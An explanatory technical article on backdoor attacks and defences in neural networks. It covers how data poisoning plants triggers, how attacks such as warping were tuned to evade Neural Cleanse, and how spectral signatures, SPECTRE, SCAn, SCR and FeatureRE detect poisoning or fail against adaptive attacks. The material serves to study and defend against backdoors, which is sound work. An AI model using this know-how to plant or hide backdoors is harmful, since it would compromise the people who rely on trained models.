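# Defining a backdoor trigger by a network's internal activations

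## Backdoors, split networks and projections

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a neural network and that appears only when an input contains a particular change, called the trigger. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list. A backdoored classifier labels ordinary pictures about as well as one without a backdoor. When a picture contains the trigger, the classifier returns a label the attacker chose, called the target label, whatever the picture shows. If M is the model, x is a clean input and x̃ is the same input with the trigger, then M(x) is the correct label and M(x̃) is the target label y_t.

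Describing a trigger by the change it makes to the picture works for a yellow square pasted into a corner, but works badly for triggers that recolour or bend the whole image. Several research groups have therefore tried to describe the trigger by its effect inside the network. They treat the activations at an intermediate layer as a point in a high-dimensional space and look for the direction in which the trigger moves that point.

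### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a user who pays someone else to train a network or downloads one ready-made. The user can test the network before relying on it, but only on clean pictures. The dishonest trainer uses data poisoning: he copies a random share of the training pictures, stamps the trigger on the copies, gives them the labels that suit the attack, and trains on the originals and copies together. The mislabelled pictures have only the trigger in common, so the easiest way for training to reduce the error on them is to associate the trigger with the attacker's label.

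Gu and colleagues first tried this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Their simplest trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the original images. They trained a separate network for each of the 90 pairs of true digit and target digit. The error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained without backdoored images, and on triggered images the networks failed to output the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time. It was enough for backdoored images to make up 10% of the training set. On photographs of American traffic signs, with a sticker about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger, three networks classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs.

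An attacker can plant a backdoor without running the training. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) assumed an attacker who knows neither the network nor the rest of the data and can only add a few pictures to the training set. The paper tested this on a face-recognition system with about 600,000 training photographs. After 57 photographs of faces with a certain pair of sunglasses drawn on were added, the system identified more than 90% of the faces wearing those sunglasses as the person the attacker had picked.

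Two numbers measure how good a backdoor is. Accuracy on clean inputs is the share of unmodified test pictures that the model labels correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered pictures that the model assigns to the target label. Neither number means much alone. For example, a broken model that assigns the target label to every picture has a perfect attack success rate. The attack success rate also needs a baseline, because even a model without a backdoor will score above zero if the test set contains pictures whose true label is the target label.

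Fu, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2023) lay out the four cases in *Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection*. A backdoored model gives clean inputs their true labels and triggered inputs the attacker's label, while a model without a backdoor gives both kinds their true labels. Adding the yellow square therefore doesn't make a model without the backdoor mislabel the picture. Whether a change to the picture is a trigger depends on a particular set of trained weights, so a definition can't describe the pixels alone.

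### The triggers that recur

Six kinds of trigger come up repeatedly. *UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023), which presents a system for reconstructing triggers from suspect models, tests all of them except the input-dependent kind. The settings below for patches, filters and colour quantisation come from that paper.

- A patch is a small fixed pattern pasted at a fixed place, as in BadNets; a typical one is a yellow square of 3 × 3 pixels in the upper right corner.
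- A blended image, the "Blend" attack of Chen and colleagues, is a second picture (they used a Hello Kitty cartoon) mixed faintly into the whole of the first.
- An image filter recolours the entire picture, like the Instagram filters named 1977, Kelvin and Moon.
- Warping, introduced by Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, bends the picture very slightly along one fixed field of displacements and adds no new content.
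- An input-dependent trigger, from Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, is a pattern that a second network draws afresh for each picture.
- Colour quantisation, the BppAttack, rounds colour values to fewer levels (5 bits, or 32 levels per channel) and uses dithering, a scatter of small errors that hides the steps.

All of these can produce strong backdoors. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, the warping attack had a 99.55% success rate with 94.15% clean accuracy, and the input-dependent attack had a 99.32% success rate with 94.65% clean accuracy.

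### A trigger as a mask and a pattern

The older definition stays entirely in the picture. In 2019 Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, wrote a triggered image as

x̃ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ t

where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The pattern t is an image of the same size as x. The mask m holds one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and the same number applies to the pixel's red, green and blue values. Where m is 1 the pattern replaces the picture, where m is 0 the picture stays as it was, and in between the two mix. A patch has m = 1 inside a small square and 0 outside. The Blend attack fits as well: Chen and colleagues compute αk + (1 − α)x, with k for the cartoon and α for the strength of the mixture, which is the same formula with m = α at every pixel and t = k.

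The purpose of the formula was trigger inversion, the reconstruction of a working trigger from a suspect model and some clean pictures. For each label in turn, Neural Cleanse searches for the m and t that minimise

ℓ(y_t, M(x̃)) + λ|m|

over the clean pictures. The first term is the classification error measured against the label under suspicion, |m| is the sum of the mask values, and λ sets how much a large mask costs. An ordinary label needs a large mask before every picture turns into it. A label with a backdoor needs only a small one, because the shortcut is already there. Neural Cleanse flags a label whose mask is abnormally small next to the others.

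This distinguished all six backdoored models from their clean counterparts. But the recovered triggers often differed from the planted ones. In one face-recognition model, the planted trigger had a mask of size 576 and the recovered one 171. In another, Trojan Square, the sizes were 3,481 and 311, and the recovered trigger was in a different part of the image. Wang and colleagues then selected the 1% of neurons in each network's second-to-last layer whose activity differed most between clean and triggered pictures, and compared their average activations. In Trojan Square these neurons averaged 2.14 on clean pictures, 17.11 with the planted trigger and 8.10 with the recovered one. In the MNIST model the averages were 1.19, 4.74 and 4.20.

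Two image changes with very different pixels can activate the same neurons, though not always equally strongly. The Trojan Square result is somewhat weaker evidence of this, because its attackers designed the trigger around chosen internal neurons. But the MNIST backdoor came from ordinary poisoning and shows the same pattern.

### Where the formula breaks

The mask-and-pattern formula makes the strong assumption that, with m and t fixed, a pixel's new value depends only on its old value. Warping violates this assumption. In WaNet, each pixel of the triggered image takes its value from a nearby location in the original, or from a weighted average of the pixels around that location.

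For example, suppose the warp gives the first pixel in a row of three the value of its right-hand neighbour. The first pixel then becomes 20 in the row (10, 20, 30) and 80 in the row (10, 80, 30). Under the formula it becomes (1 − m)·10 + m·t in both rows, so no choice of m and t can produce both values.

The formula covers only some filters. It covers a filter that fades every pixel towards one colour, because that is a blend. It does not cover a black-and-white filter, which sets each colour channel from all three. If the filter averages the channels, a pure red pixel (255, 0, 0) gets a red value of 85, while a white pixel (255, 255, 255) keeps its red value of 255. The formula would have to give both pixels the same new red value, because they started with the same one. It does not cover colour quantisation either, because rounding changes values in steps, whereas the formula makes the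 new value a linear function of the old one.

If m and t could vary from picture to picture, the formula would fit any altered image, since m = 1 and t = x̃ reproduces any image, so it couldn't define a trigger. Input-dependent triggers come close to this. Nguyen and Tran's 2020 attack uses the original formula, but a generator network supplies a new pattern for each picture, and they train the classifier to ignore patterns made for other pictures. When they pasted mismatched patterns onto CIFAR-10 images, the classifier still gave the correct label 88.16% of the time. Their attack also weakens the usual way of distinguishing a backdoor from an adversarial example, which is a small alteration computed to fool an ordinary network on one specific image. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang and colleagues distinguished the two by noting that one backdoor trigger works on arbitrary pictures. In Nguyen and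 Tran's attack each trigger works on its own picture, so the remaining difference is that somebody trained the network to respond.

The UNICORN experiments show the practical drawback. Wang and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on several backdoored CIFAR-10 networks, using ten clean pictures per class, and measured how often the recovered trigger produced the target label on new pictures.

| Planted trigger | Success rate of the trigger recovered by Neural Cleanse |
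|---|---|
| Patch | 92.40% |
| Blended image | 90.75% |
| Filter (1977, Kelvin, Moon) | 63.63%, 67.46%, 73.93% |
| Warping | 61.90% |
| Colour quantisation | 55.83% |

The planted triggers all succeeded more than 95% of the time. These figures come from the designers of a competing method, but the drop occurs where the algebra predicts it. The lower figures are still well above zero, but this doesn't show that the search partly recovered the warp or the filter, because a search that optimises for misclassification can find a pixel pattern that pushes many pictures to the target label without resembling what the attacker planted. UNICORN's remedy keeps the formula but applies it after translating the picture into another representation, and adds a condition on the network's internal activity.

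The WaNet experiments pose a greater problem for any definition based on the input. Nguyen and Tran first trained their networks with plain poisoning. The attack succeeded, but the networks had learned pixel-level artefacts of the warping procedure instead of the warp, so the attacker's description of the trigger matched the change made to the pictures but not what the networks responded to. Neural Cleanse detected these networks easily. Nguyen and Tran then added a third kind of training example. With probability 0.2, they applied the warp to a picture with random noise added to the warp and kept the picture's correct label, so that only the exact warp would trigger the backdoor.

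### Cutting the network in two

A neural network computes in layers, each taking the numbers that the previous one produced. One can therefore stop after any layer and regard the network as two functions, one feeding the other:

M(x) = g(h(x)).

The feature extractor h runs from the input to the cut, and the classifier head g runs from the cut to the label. The output h(x) is a list of numbers called the activation vector of x. In the digit classifier of Gu and colleagues, for example, the last convolutional layer and the averaging step after it produce 32 maps of 4 × 4 values, so h(x) has 512 numbers. Because g receives only this vector, h(x̃) and h(x) must differ if x̃ leads to the target label and x does not, whether the attacker used a sticker or a warp.

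A backdoored network's activations differ between clean and triggered inputs by construction, but whether the difference is simple enough to be useful is an empirical question. *BadNets* provides some evidence. Gu and colleagues averaged the activations in the last convolutional layer of a backdoored traffic-sign network over clean and over triggered pictures. Three groups of neurons were active only when the trigger was present, while the others hardly changed. The neurons stayed active on triggered pictures after the network's later layers were retrained for Swedish signs. Multiplying the weights that feed these neurons by 20 lowered accuracy on triggered Swedish signs from 61.6% to 45.1%, and on clean ones from 74.9% to 68.3%. The neurons therefore carried the backdoor's effect, although the loss on clean pictures suggests that they also had some part in ordinary classification.

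The network can be cut anywhere, as long as h(x) contains everything g uses. If some connections skip over layers, the cut has to fall between blocks, not inside one. Convolutional image networks are usually cut after the last convolutional layer. UNICORN does this by default, on the grounds that the features there are well abstracted, but its definitions allow other splits. Another option is to cut just after the pooling step that follows, which averages each feature map to a single number. Pooling makes the vector much shorter but discards position, so a response confined to one corner is diluted by the rest of the map.

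Transformers, the type of network behind language models and many newer image models, have no convolutional layer at which to split the network. They break the input into tokens (pieces of words, or small squares of an image), and each token has a vector to which every layer adds its output. This running sum is called the residual stream. A researcher picks a layer and usually reads the stream at one token or averages it over several. Since g takes the vectors of all the tokens as input, the vector at one token is only part of h(x).

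The network can be cut at any layer, but the choice affects what one finds. If the cut is at the input, h(x) is the picture itself, so cutting the network gains nothing. If it is at the output, h(x) is the list of label scores, and the "direction of the trigger" is just the score of the target label. Cuts near the output partly share this problem, because a triggered picture and a clean picture of the target class both lead to the same label. Cuts near the input may come before the network has combined the parts of the trigger. Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters devoted to the trigger in their digit networks. In their traffic-sign networks, where the sticker appeared at many sizes and angles, they found no such filters and saw a clear response only in the last convolutional layer.

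### Projection length

The remaining tool is a way of measuring how far an activation vector reaches in a given direction. A unit direction u is a vector with as many entries as h(x) and with length 1, meaning that the squares of its entries add up to 1. The projection length of x along u is the dot product

u·h(x) = u₁h₁(x) + u₂h₂(x) + … + uₙhₙ(x),

that is, each activation times the matching entry of u, all added up. If u has a 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else, the projection length is simply the activation of one neuron. Gu and colleagues' inspection of single neurons is thus a special case. A general direction can draw on many neurons at once, which matters when the network has spread its response to the trigger over a whole layer.

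In an example layer with three neurons, a clean picture produces the activation vector (2, 1, 0), and the same picture with the trigger produces (2, 1, 5). Along u = (0, 0, 1), the projection lengths are 0 and 5. A tilted direction, u = (0.6, 0, 0.8), also has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Along it, the projection lengths are 0.6·2 + 0.8·0 = 1.2 for the clean picture and 0.6·2 + 0.8·5 = 5.2 for the triggered one.

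The tilted direction is the worse detector, even though the triggered picture has a slightly larger projection along it (5.2 against 5). The trigger changes the projection by only 4 along the tilted direction, against 5 along (0, 0, 1). The other 1.2 comes from the first neuron, which the trigger did not change. A clean picture with the activation vector (6, 1, 2) would also score 5.2 along the tilted direction, but only 2 along (0, 0, 1). In general, the change in projection is u·(h(x̃) − h(x)), and for a single picture it is largest when u points along the shift from h(x) to h(x̃). With many pictures the shifts differ, so one has to decide what "largest" means.

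The projection length can be negative. Along u = (0, 0, −1), the same two pictures have projection lengths 0 and −5. Reversing u flips the sign of every projection length but not the size of the change, so a definition based only on the absolute change cannot distinguish u from −u. A rule such as "treat the input as triggered if its projection exceeds 3" does depend on whether it uses u or −u. Projection lengths can be negative even in layers whose neurons never output negative values, because the entries of u can be negative.

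A projection of 5 is meaningless without knowing what clean pictures score at the same layer. The backdoor neurons identified by Neural Cleanse had an average activation of 4.74 on triggered digits and 1,172.29 on triggered faces from the YouTube Face data set. On clean faces from that set, their average was 137.21, far higher than on the triggered digits.

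## Spectral signatures: the direction of greatest variance

A defender usually can't compare a picture with its own triggered copy, as the worked examples above did, because the trigger is unknown. But defenders who trained the network themselves on outside data still have the training set, which contains the poisoned pictures. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, showed that the training set is often enough to find them. Among the training pictures with the target label, the poisoned ones can stretch the cloud of activation vectors in one direction, and a standard matrix computation finds the direction of greatest stretch.

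### The procedure

The method treats each label separately.

1. Train the network on the whole training set, poisoned pictures included.
2. Compute the activation vector h(x) of every training picture with the label in question.
3. Subtract the average of these vectors, h̄, from each of them, and stack the results as the rows of a matrix.
4. Take the top right singular vector of the matrix. This is the unit direction u along which the rows have the greatest variance.
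5. Give each picture the score (u·(h(x) − h̄))².
6. Remove the highest-scoring pictures, 1.5 times as many as the presumed number of poisoned ones.

After doing this for every label, the defender trains a new network from scratch on the remaining pictures.

The score is the squared length of a projection, measured from the average. It is squared because the matrix computation may return either u or −u, and the defender can't tell which side of the average the poisoned pictures are on.

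The defender has to guess an upper limit for the number of poisoned pictures, but doesn't need to know the target label, since the method removes pictures from every label. Finding u doesn't by itself prove that there is a backdoor, because every cloud of points has a direction of greatest variance.

### Why poisoned pictures add variance

Under the target label there are two groups of pictures, clean and poisoned. Let ε be the poisoned share and Δ the vector from the clean group's mean activation to the poisoned group's. The overall mean then lies ε|Δ| away from the clean mean and (1 − ε)|Δ| away from the poisoned one. Squaring these distances and weighting them by the sizes of the groups gives

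(1 − ε)·ε²|Δ|² + ε·(1 − ε)²|Δ|² = ε(1 − ε)|Δ|².

This is the variance that the gap between the groups adds along Δ, on top of the variance within each group. The gap adds no variance in directions perpendicular to Δ.

Suppose 10% of the pictures are poisoned, |Δ| is 5, and the natural variance is 1 in every direction. The gap adds 0.1 · 0.9 · 25 = 2.25 to the variance along Δ, bringing it to 3.25. The variance in every perpendicular direction is still 1, so the method finds Δ.

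Suppose that one direction at right angles to Δ has a natural variance of 4, perhaps because some of the birds are in flight and others are perched. The method returns this direction instead, since 4 is more than 3.25. The two groups have the same mean along it, so if they also have the same spread, about 10% of the removed pictures will be poisoned, which is no better than removing pictures at random. For the method to return the direction of Δ again, |Δ| would have to exceed 5.77, or the poisoned share would have to exceed 14%.

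Poisoned examples that make up a small share of the training data are hard to find for the same reason. With ε = 0.01, the gap adds only 0.25. Attacks can often succeed with a share this small. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which applies the method to models of program code, every attack configuration reached a 100% success rate, even with 1% of the training data poisoned.

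Δ is also not exactly the trigger's effect, because it compares poisoned pictures with clean pictures of the target label, whereas the mean-difference direction compares each picture with its own clean version. If the poisoned pictures are planes labelled as birds, Δ can include any difference between planes and birds that the network still represents. The direction of greatest variance is therefore good for finding poisoned training examples but describes the trigger only loosely.

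### How far apart the means must lie

Tran and colleagues define when the method should work. Let X be an activation vector, μ the mean of the clean and poisoned vectors together, and u the direction of greatest variance of the mixture. For a poisoned share ε below 1/2, the two groups are ε-spectrally separable if there is a threshold t > 0 such that

- P(|u·(X − μ)| > t) < ε for clean X, and
- P(|u·(X − μ)| < t) < ε for poisoned X.

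The definition requires that less than a fraction ε of the clean vectors lie beyond the threshold and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned vectors lie within it. This is weaker than it sounds, because with 900 clean and 100 poisoned pictures, a threshold that meets the definition could flag 89 clean pictures and 91 poisoned ones.

The paper's main lemma gives a sufficient condition. If neither group has a natural variance above σ² in any direction, and

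|Δ|² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

then the groups are ε-spectrally separable. The proof has two steps. With such a large gap, the term ε(1 − ε)|Δ|² dominates the variance so strongly that u must point nearly along Δ: the squared projection of Δ onto u is at least two thirds of |Δ|². Chebyshev's inequality then limits how many vectors can stray far from their own group's mean. In any direction, at most σ²/t² of a group lies more than t away from it.

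In the first example, with ε = 0.1 and σ² = 1, the lemma requires |Δ| to be at least √60, or about 7.75. The actual value is only 5, even though u points along Δ. The lemma's bound is conservative because it has to hold for distributions of any shape, and Tran and colleagues did not try to find the best constant. If both groups are normally distributed, a threshold of 2.5 would flag about 2.4% of the clean pictures and miss about 2.3% of the poisoned ones, so the groups are still separable. In the second example, σ² is 4 because the bound has to cover the noisiest direction, so the required distance doubles to about 15.5.

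### The first experiments

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training pictures per label. They marked pictures from one class with a coloured pixel, an X or an L, gave them the target label, and added 250 or 500 of them to the training set. They read the activations at the second-to-last block of a residual network. Across eight combinations of trigger and target, the attack success rate was between 74.2% and 99.9% before the method removed suspect pictures, and between 0% and 8.3% after retraining. The 8.3% was close to the 8.0% that a network trained on clean data scored on the same pictures. At worst, the method missed 57 of 250 poisoned pictures, but the retrained network followed the trigger only 2.0% of the time.

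The singular values, which measure the spread along each of the top directions, fit the explanation well. For clean pictures of cats, the three largest were 1,017, 892 and 878. Adding poisoned pictures of cars labelled as cats changed them to 1,884, 1,031 and 914. The new second and third values were only slightly larger than the old first and second, as if the poison had added one new direction with a greater spread than the existing ones.

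The same computation on the raw pixels did not reveal the poison, so the network's processing had made it detectable. The lengths of the activation vectors alone did not reveal it either, because the lengths for poisoned and clean images overlapped substantially.

Tran and colleagues also tried to raise the natural variance by merging cats and dogs into a single class of pets. The method still removed every poisoned car from that class in all eight tests. This does test the weak point, but only mildly, because cats and dogs look rather similar.

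### Whitening the activations

Noisy directions like the one in the worked example are a common problem. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, found that the direction separating poisoned from clean pictures often has little natural variance, so other directions have more variance and rank above it. They added a single-pixel trigger to CIFAR-10 pictures of trucks, labelled them as deer, and measured the attack success rate after removing suspected pictures and retraining.

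| Poisoned pictures | No defence | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 0.1% |
| 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 0.0% |

With 125 poisoned pictures, the original method made things worse by removing clean deer, which raised the poisoned share. The result with 250 was also much worse than most results in the 2018 paper, which used other pairs of classes and other triggers. Success on one trigger is evidently weak evidence of success on another, even with the same number of poisoned pictures.

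SPECTRE fixes this by whitening, which rescales the activation space so that the clean vectors have variance 1 in every direction. In the worked example, whitening halves all distances along the noisy direction and leaves those along Δ unchanged. The noisy direction then has variance 1 and Δ has variance 3.25, so Δ is again the direction of greatest variance.

The defender doesn't know which vectors are clean. Whitening with the ordinary covariance of the mixture would also shrink the variance along Δ from 3.25 to 1, erasing the signature. SPECTRE instead uses a robust estimate of the covariance, which a minority of bad examples can change only slightly. This estimate needs far more data than the 5,000 pictures available for each label, because each activation vector has 4,096 entries. SPECTRE therefore first keeps only the top directions of the mixture. The method worked only with 55 or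 fewer directions in one experiment but needed at least 85 in another, so SPECTRE chooses the number for each case.

Hayase and colleagues tested whether the robust estimate matters. With 250 poisoned pictures and a periodic pattern as the trigger, the method removed 2 of the poisoned pictures without whitening, 105 with ordinary whitening and 248 with robust whitening.

SPECTRE also uses more than one direction. Its score is the sum of the squared projections along all the remaining directions, with more weight on those where the whitened vectors still vary most. In an experiment with 500 poisoned pictures, scoring by the top direction alone left 118 of them in the training set, while the weighted score left none. Little theory supports this approach, although *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* proves in a simplified setting that a defence built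 on SPECTRE stops the network from learning the backdoor.

### Identity and variation

Another way to learn what natural variance looks like is to take it from all the labels together. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, assume that every activation vector is a sum

h(x) = μ_y + e,

where μ_y is an identity vector shared by all pictures of class y, and e is variation such as lighting, pose or facial expression. They further assume that e has the same distribution in every class. A clean label then has one identity vector, while the target label has two, μ₁ for its clean pictures and μ₂ for the poisoned ones.

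The method, called SCAn, estimates the covariance S of the variation from a small set of clean pictures. It then splits each label's pictures into two provisional groups, estimates μ₁ and μ₂, and reassigns the pictures according to their projections on

v = S⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂),

repeating the last two steps. Finally, a likelihood-ratio test checks whether two groups describe the label's activations better than one. Unlike the 2018 method, SCAn therefore gives a verdict on each label.

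The factor S⁻¹ turns the direction away from axes with high variance, which separates the groups better than the direction in which their means differ most. For example, suppose two neurons have natural variances of 1 and 4, and the group means differ by (3, 4). Along that difference, the means are 5 apart and the standard deviation is 1.71, so the gap is 2.9 standard deviations. Multiplying by S⁻¹ gives the direction (3, 1). Along it, the means are only 4.1 apart, but the standard deviation is 1.14, so the gap is 3.6 standard deviations.

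Tang and colleagues designed SCAn for backdoors whose trigger works only on pictures from a particular class. The network then has to combine the trigger with the rest of the picture, and the poisoned activations look more like clean ones. On traffic signs, the two groups overlapped when plotted along the two directions of greatest variance. Tang and colleagues claim that spectral signatures also fail in this case, but they give no results for them.

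The assumption that all classes vary in the same ways is plausible for faces and traffic signs, but less so for CIFAR-10, whose classes include both frogs and trucks.

### When the groups do not separate

All these methods rely on latent separability, which means that the poisoned and clean pictures under the target label form separate clusters of activations, while the pictures under each other label form just one. Qi, Xie and colleagues, who use this term in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (2022), discuss two possible reasons for it. The network may learn a very strong response to the trigger, because that response has to override everything else in the picture. Or it may learn the trigger as a separate shortcut, largely unrelated to the features it uses for ordinary pictures.

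The assumption held up fairly well against six existing attacks on CIFAR-10. SPECTRE removed at least 96.4% of the poisoned pictures for each attack, and the original method removed between 53.8% and 98.0%. For a backdoor restricted to one source class, the original method removed 62.9% of the poisoned pictures and SCAn removed all of them, which partly supports the claim of Tang and colleagues. But SCAn removed none of the pictures poisoned with a faint blended image.

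The network's structure doesn't force the groups apart. A working backdoor only needs h(x̃) to differ from h(x), and h(x̃) may lie among the activations of clean pictures with the target label. Qi and colleagues showed that some attacks come close to this even when the attacker doesn't control the training. The four defences they tested, including SPECTRE, missed most of the poisoned pictures, and the backdoors survived retraining. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that every defence has to assume something about the data or the attack, and that an attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it.

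When Qi and colleagues used the true labels to fit the best linear boundary between poisoned and clean pictures, they still found a difference, though a much smaller one. So the two groups still differed along some direction, but the defences couldn't find it without the labels.

### Evaluations from 2026

The original method also fails against an ordinary attack when too much of the training set is poisoned. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, trained a small residual network on CIFAR-10 with a white square as the trigger. The paper reports the method's AUROC, the probability that a random poisoned picture scores higher than a random clean one (0.5 for guessing). The AUROC fell from 0.934 with 1% of the training set poisoned to 0.811 with 5% and 0.545 with 10%.

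Ten percent of CIFAR-10's training set is 5,000 pictures, as many as the target label had to begin with, so half of the pictures under that label were poisoned. The definition of separability requires ε < 1/2, so it doesn't cover this case. Although ε(1 − ε) is largest at ε = 1/2, the overall mean then lies midway between the groups, and squaring gives both the same typical score, so the score can be useless even when the direction is exactly right.

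The fall from 0.934 to 0.811 is less serious. Tamang replaces each score with its rank within its label. If Tamang then pools the ranks from all labels, even a perfect ordering would reach only about 0.96, 0.85 and 0.78 at the three poisoning rates.

A newer method avoids the squaring by using clean pictures as a reference point. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates each training picture's activation vector by the best weighted average of vectors from clean pictures with the same label, then subtracts that average. The remainder is the part of the vector that the clean pictures can't account for. For each label, SCR looks for a group of remainders that are shifted away from zero in the same way, and for suspicious labels it scores every picture by its projection along that shift. The projection's sign is meaningful because clean pictures should lie near zero.

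With 30 clean pictures per label, SCR found on average more than 99.5% of the poisoned pictures on each of three datasets, with fewer than 2% false alarms. The tests covered twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on each of the other two datasets, including a source-specific attack and one designed by Qi and colleagues. SCR had a higher average detection rate than eight other methods, including SPECTRE, even though Yang and colleagues gave SPECTRE the target label and the number of poisoned pictures. These figures come from SCR's designers, and because they are averages, SCR could have done poorly on a single attack. SCR also needs pictures known to be clean, which the 2018 method did not, and it picks out suspicious labels on the assumption that the attacker chose only one target.

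## FeatureRE: the trigger as a hyperplane in feature space

Someone who downloads a trained network doesn't have its training set, so they can't search it for poisoned pictures. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, proposed a test that needs only the network and about ten clean pictures per class. Their system, FeatureRE, performs trigger inversion like Neural Cleanse, but it restricts how the trigger may change the activations as well as the picture. The restriction on activations is based on the paper's claim that the activation vectors of triggered inputs lie near a hyperplane, whatever the trigger looks like in pixels.

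### Hyperplanes and projection lengths

A hyperplane is the set of all points z that satisfy

u·z = c

for a fixed unit direction u and a fixed number c. In other words, a hyperplane contains exactly the points whose projection length along u is c. In a layer with three neurons it is an ordinary flat plane at right angles to u. In a layer with n neurons it has n − 1 dimensions, because the equation fixes one number and leaves everything else free. The distance from a point z to the hyperplane is |u·z − c|, so triggered inputs lie near a hyperplane if they all have roughly the same projection length along some direction.

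Suppose a trigger always sets the third of three neurons to 5. A triggered image of a ship might produce the activations (2, 1, 5), and a triggered image of a frog (0, 4, 5). Both points lie on the hyperplane with u = (0, 0, 1) and c = 5, although the other two neurons still distinguish the ship from the frog.

### The argument for the claim

Wang and colleagues start from the fact that a trigger works on any picture. Once the network has recognised the trigger, changing the rest of the picture doesn't change the label. They infer that the activations representing the trigger are "orthogonal" to the other activations and form a hyperplane.

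The premise supports only the weaker claim that a successful backdoor puts triggered inputs on the same side of certain hyperplanes, not necessarily all on one hyperplane. *TrojanZoo* (2020), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, notes that many classifier heads are a single linear layer. Such a head outputs the target label when that label's score is higher than every other score, and each comparison has the form u·z > c. If c is 4, a trigger that pushes one picture to a projection length of 5 and another to 50 works on both.

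The evidence that triggered inputs gather near a common value comes from plots of network activations. Wang and colleagues trained backdoored networks on CIFAR-10 with six attacks. Four used patches, filters, warping and input-dependent triggers, respectively. The other two were SIG, which overlays a wave pattern, and a clean-label attack, which poisons pictures without changing their labels. Wang and colleagues then plotted activations from the last convolutional layer in three dimensions. The two horizontal axes are the directions of greatest variance among clean training pictures. The vertical axis is the length of the vector formed by the activations of the 3% of neurons that mattered most to the backdoor. These neurons were selected with SHAP, a method for estimating how much each neuron contributes to an output. Most triggered inputs had a similar height, and clean inputs did not.

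These plots don't quite show a hyperplane, because the height is the length of a vector, not of its projection. With two selected neurons, the activations (3, 4) and (5, 0) both give a height of 5, and the points with that height form a circle, whereas a hyperplane would be a straight line. Triggered and clean inputs would also be expected to differ along this axis, since Wang and colleagues chose the neurons for their part in the backdoor.

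### A mask over single neurons

FeatureRE doesn't search for a general direction u. It defines its hyperplane as

H = {z : m ⊙ z = m ⊙ t},

where m is now a mask over activations instead of pixels, and t is a pattern of activation values. Wherever m is not zero, the equation requires zᵢ = tᵢ. Each such requirement is a hyperplane whose u has a 1 for one neuron and 0 for all the others. With k neurons in the mask, H is the intersection of k of these hyperplanes, so it is a hyperplane in the strict sense only if k is 1. By default the mask can cover 5% of the layer. In a ResNet18, the network used for most of the CIFAR-10 tests, the last convolutional layer has 8,192 activations, so k can be about 410.

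Fixing 410 activations is a much stronger condition than lying on one hyperplane, because it fixes the projection length along every direction built from those neurons. But the mask can't describe a trigger whose effect is constant only along a direction that combines several neurons. For example, (2, 1, 5) and (6, 1, 2) both have a projection length of 5.2 along (0.6, 0, 0.8), though their first and third activations differ. Wang and colleagues later restated the idea with a general direction in UNICORN, but their search still uses a mask.

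The mask also makes literal orthogonality trivial. If every entry of m is 0 or 1, then m ⊙ z and (1 − m) ⊙ z are never non-zero in the same place, so their dot product is zero in any network, backdoored or not. The substantive claim is that the masked neurons determine the label regardless of what the other neurons do.

### The search

For each pair of source and target labels, FeatureRE trains a small image-to-image network F, which turns a clean picture x into a candidate triggered picture F(x). F is a U-Net, a standard architecture for altering images, and can learn changes such as warps and filters that no fixed pixel mask can express. FeatureRE adjusts the mask m at the same time. It doesn't choose t freely, but sets it to the average masked activations of the pictures F produces. The search minimises

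ℓ(y_t, g((1 − m) ⊙ h(x) + m ⊙ t)).

The expression inside g takes the activations of a clean picture and replaces the masked ones with t. The search has three constraints.

- The mean squared difference between F(x) and x, measured on normalised pixel values, is at most 0.15. This keeps the altered picture similar to the original.
- The masked activations of F(x) have a standard deviation of at most 0.25 across pictures. This is the hyperplane constraint, since a standard deviation of zero would put every F(x) exactly on H.
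- The mask covers at most 5% of the layer.

In each round, FeatureRE first computes the loss on a batch of clean pictures, adds a penalty if the pixel change or the standard deviation is over its limit, and updates F. It then recomputes the loss, adds a penalty if the mask is too large, and updates m. After at most 400 rounds, it reports a backdoor if the splice produces the target label for more than 80% of the pictures.

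This test never runs F(x) through the whole network to see what label it gets. F(x) can change every activation in the layer, while the splice changes only the masked ones, so FeatureRE could flag a network even if the recovered change to the picture doesn't work as a trigger. Wang and colleagues compare recovered and real triggers for filter, blended and SIG backdoors, and the activations look similar, but they show only nine pictures.

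Networks with no planted backdoor still have universal adversarial patterns, which are single changes that fool them on most pictures. FeatureRE's search alone evidently can't reliably distinguish these patterns from planted triggers, so the method needs a separate test, taken from other work.

### The results from 2022

The experiments covered four datasets, five main architectures and seven attacks. Wang and colleagues report an average detection accuracy of 93% for FeatureRE across the six main comparisons, each with equal numbers of clean and backdoored networks. Four earlier inversion methods averaged 17 to 35 percentage points less. Most of the advantage came from triggers that are not patches. TABOR, which searches for a pixel pattern, scored 93% on patches but only 50% to 55% on the filter, warping and input-dependent triggers of the CIFAR-10 tests. K-arm, another pixel-based method,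 scored 100% on patches, compared with 98% for FeatureRE.

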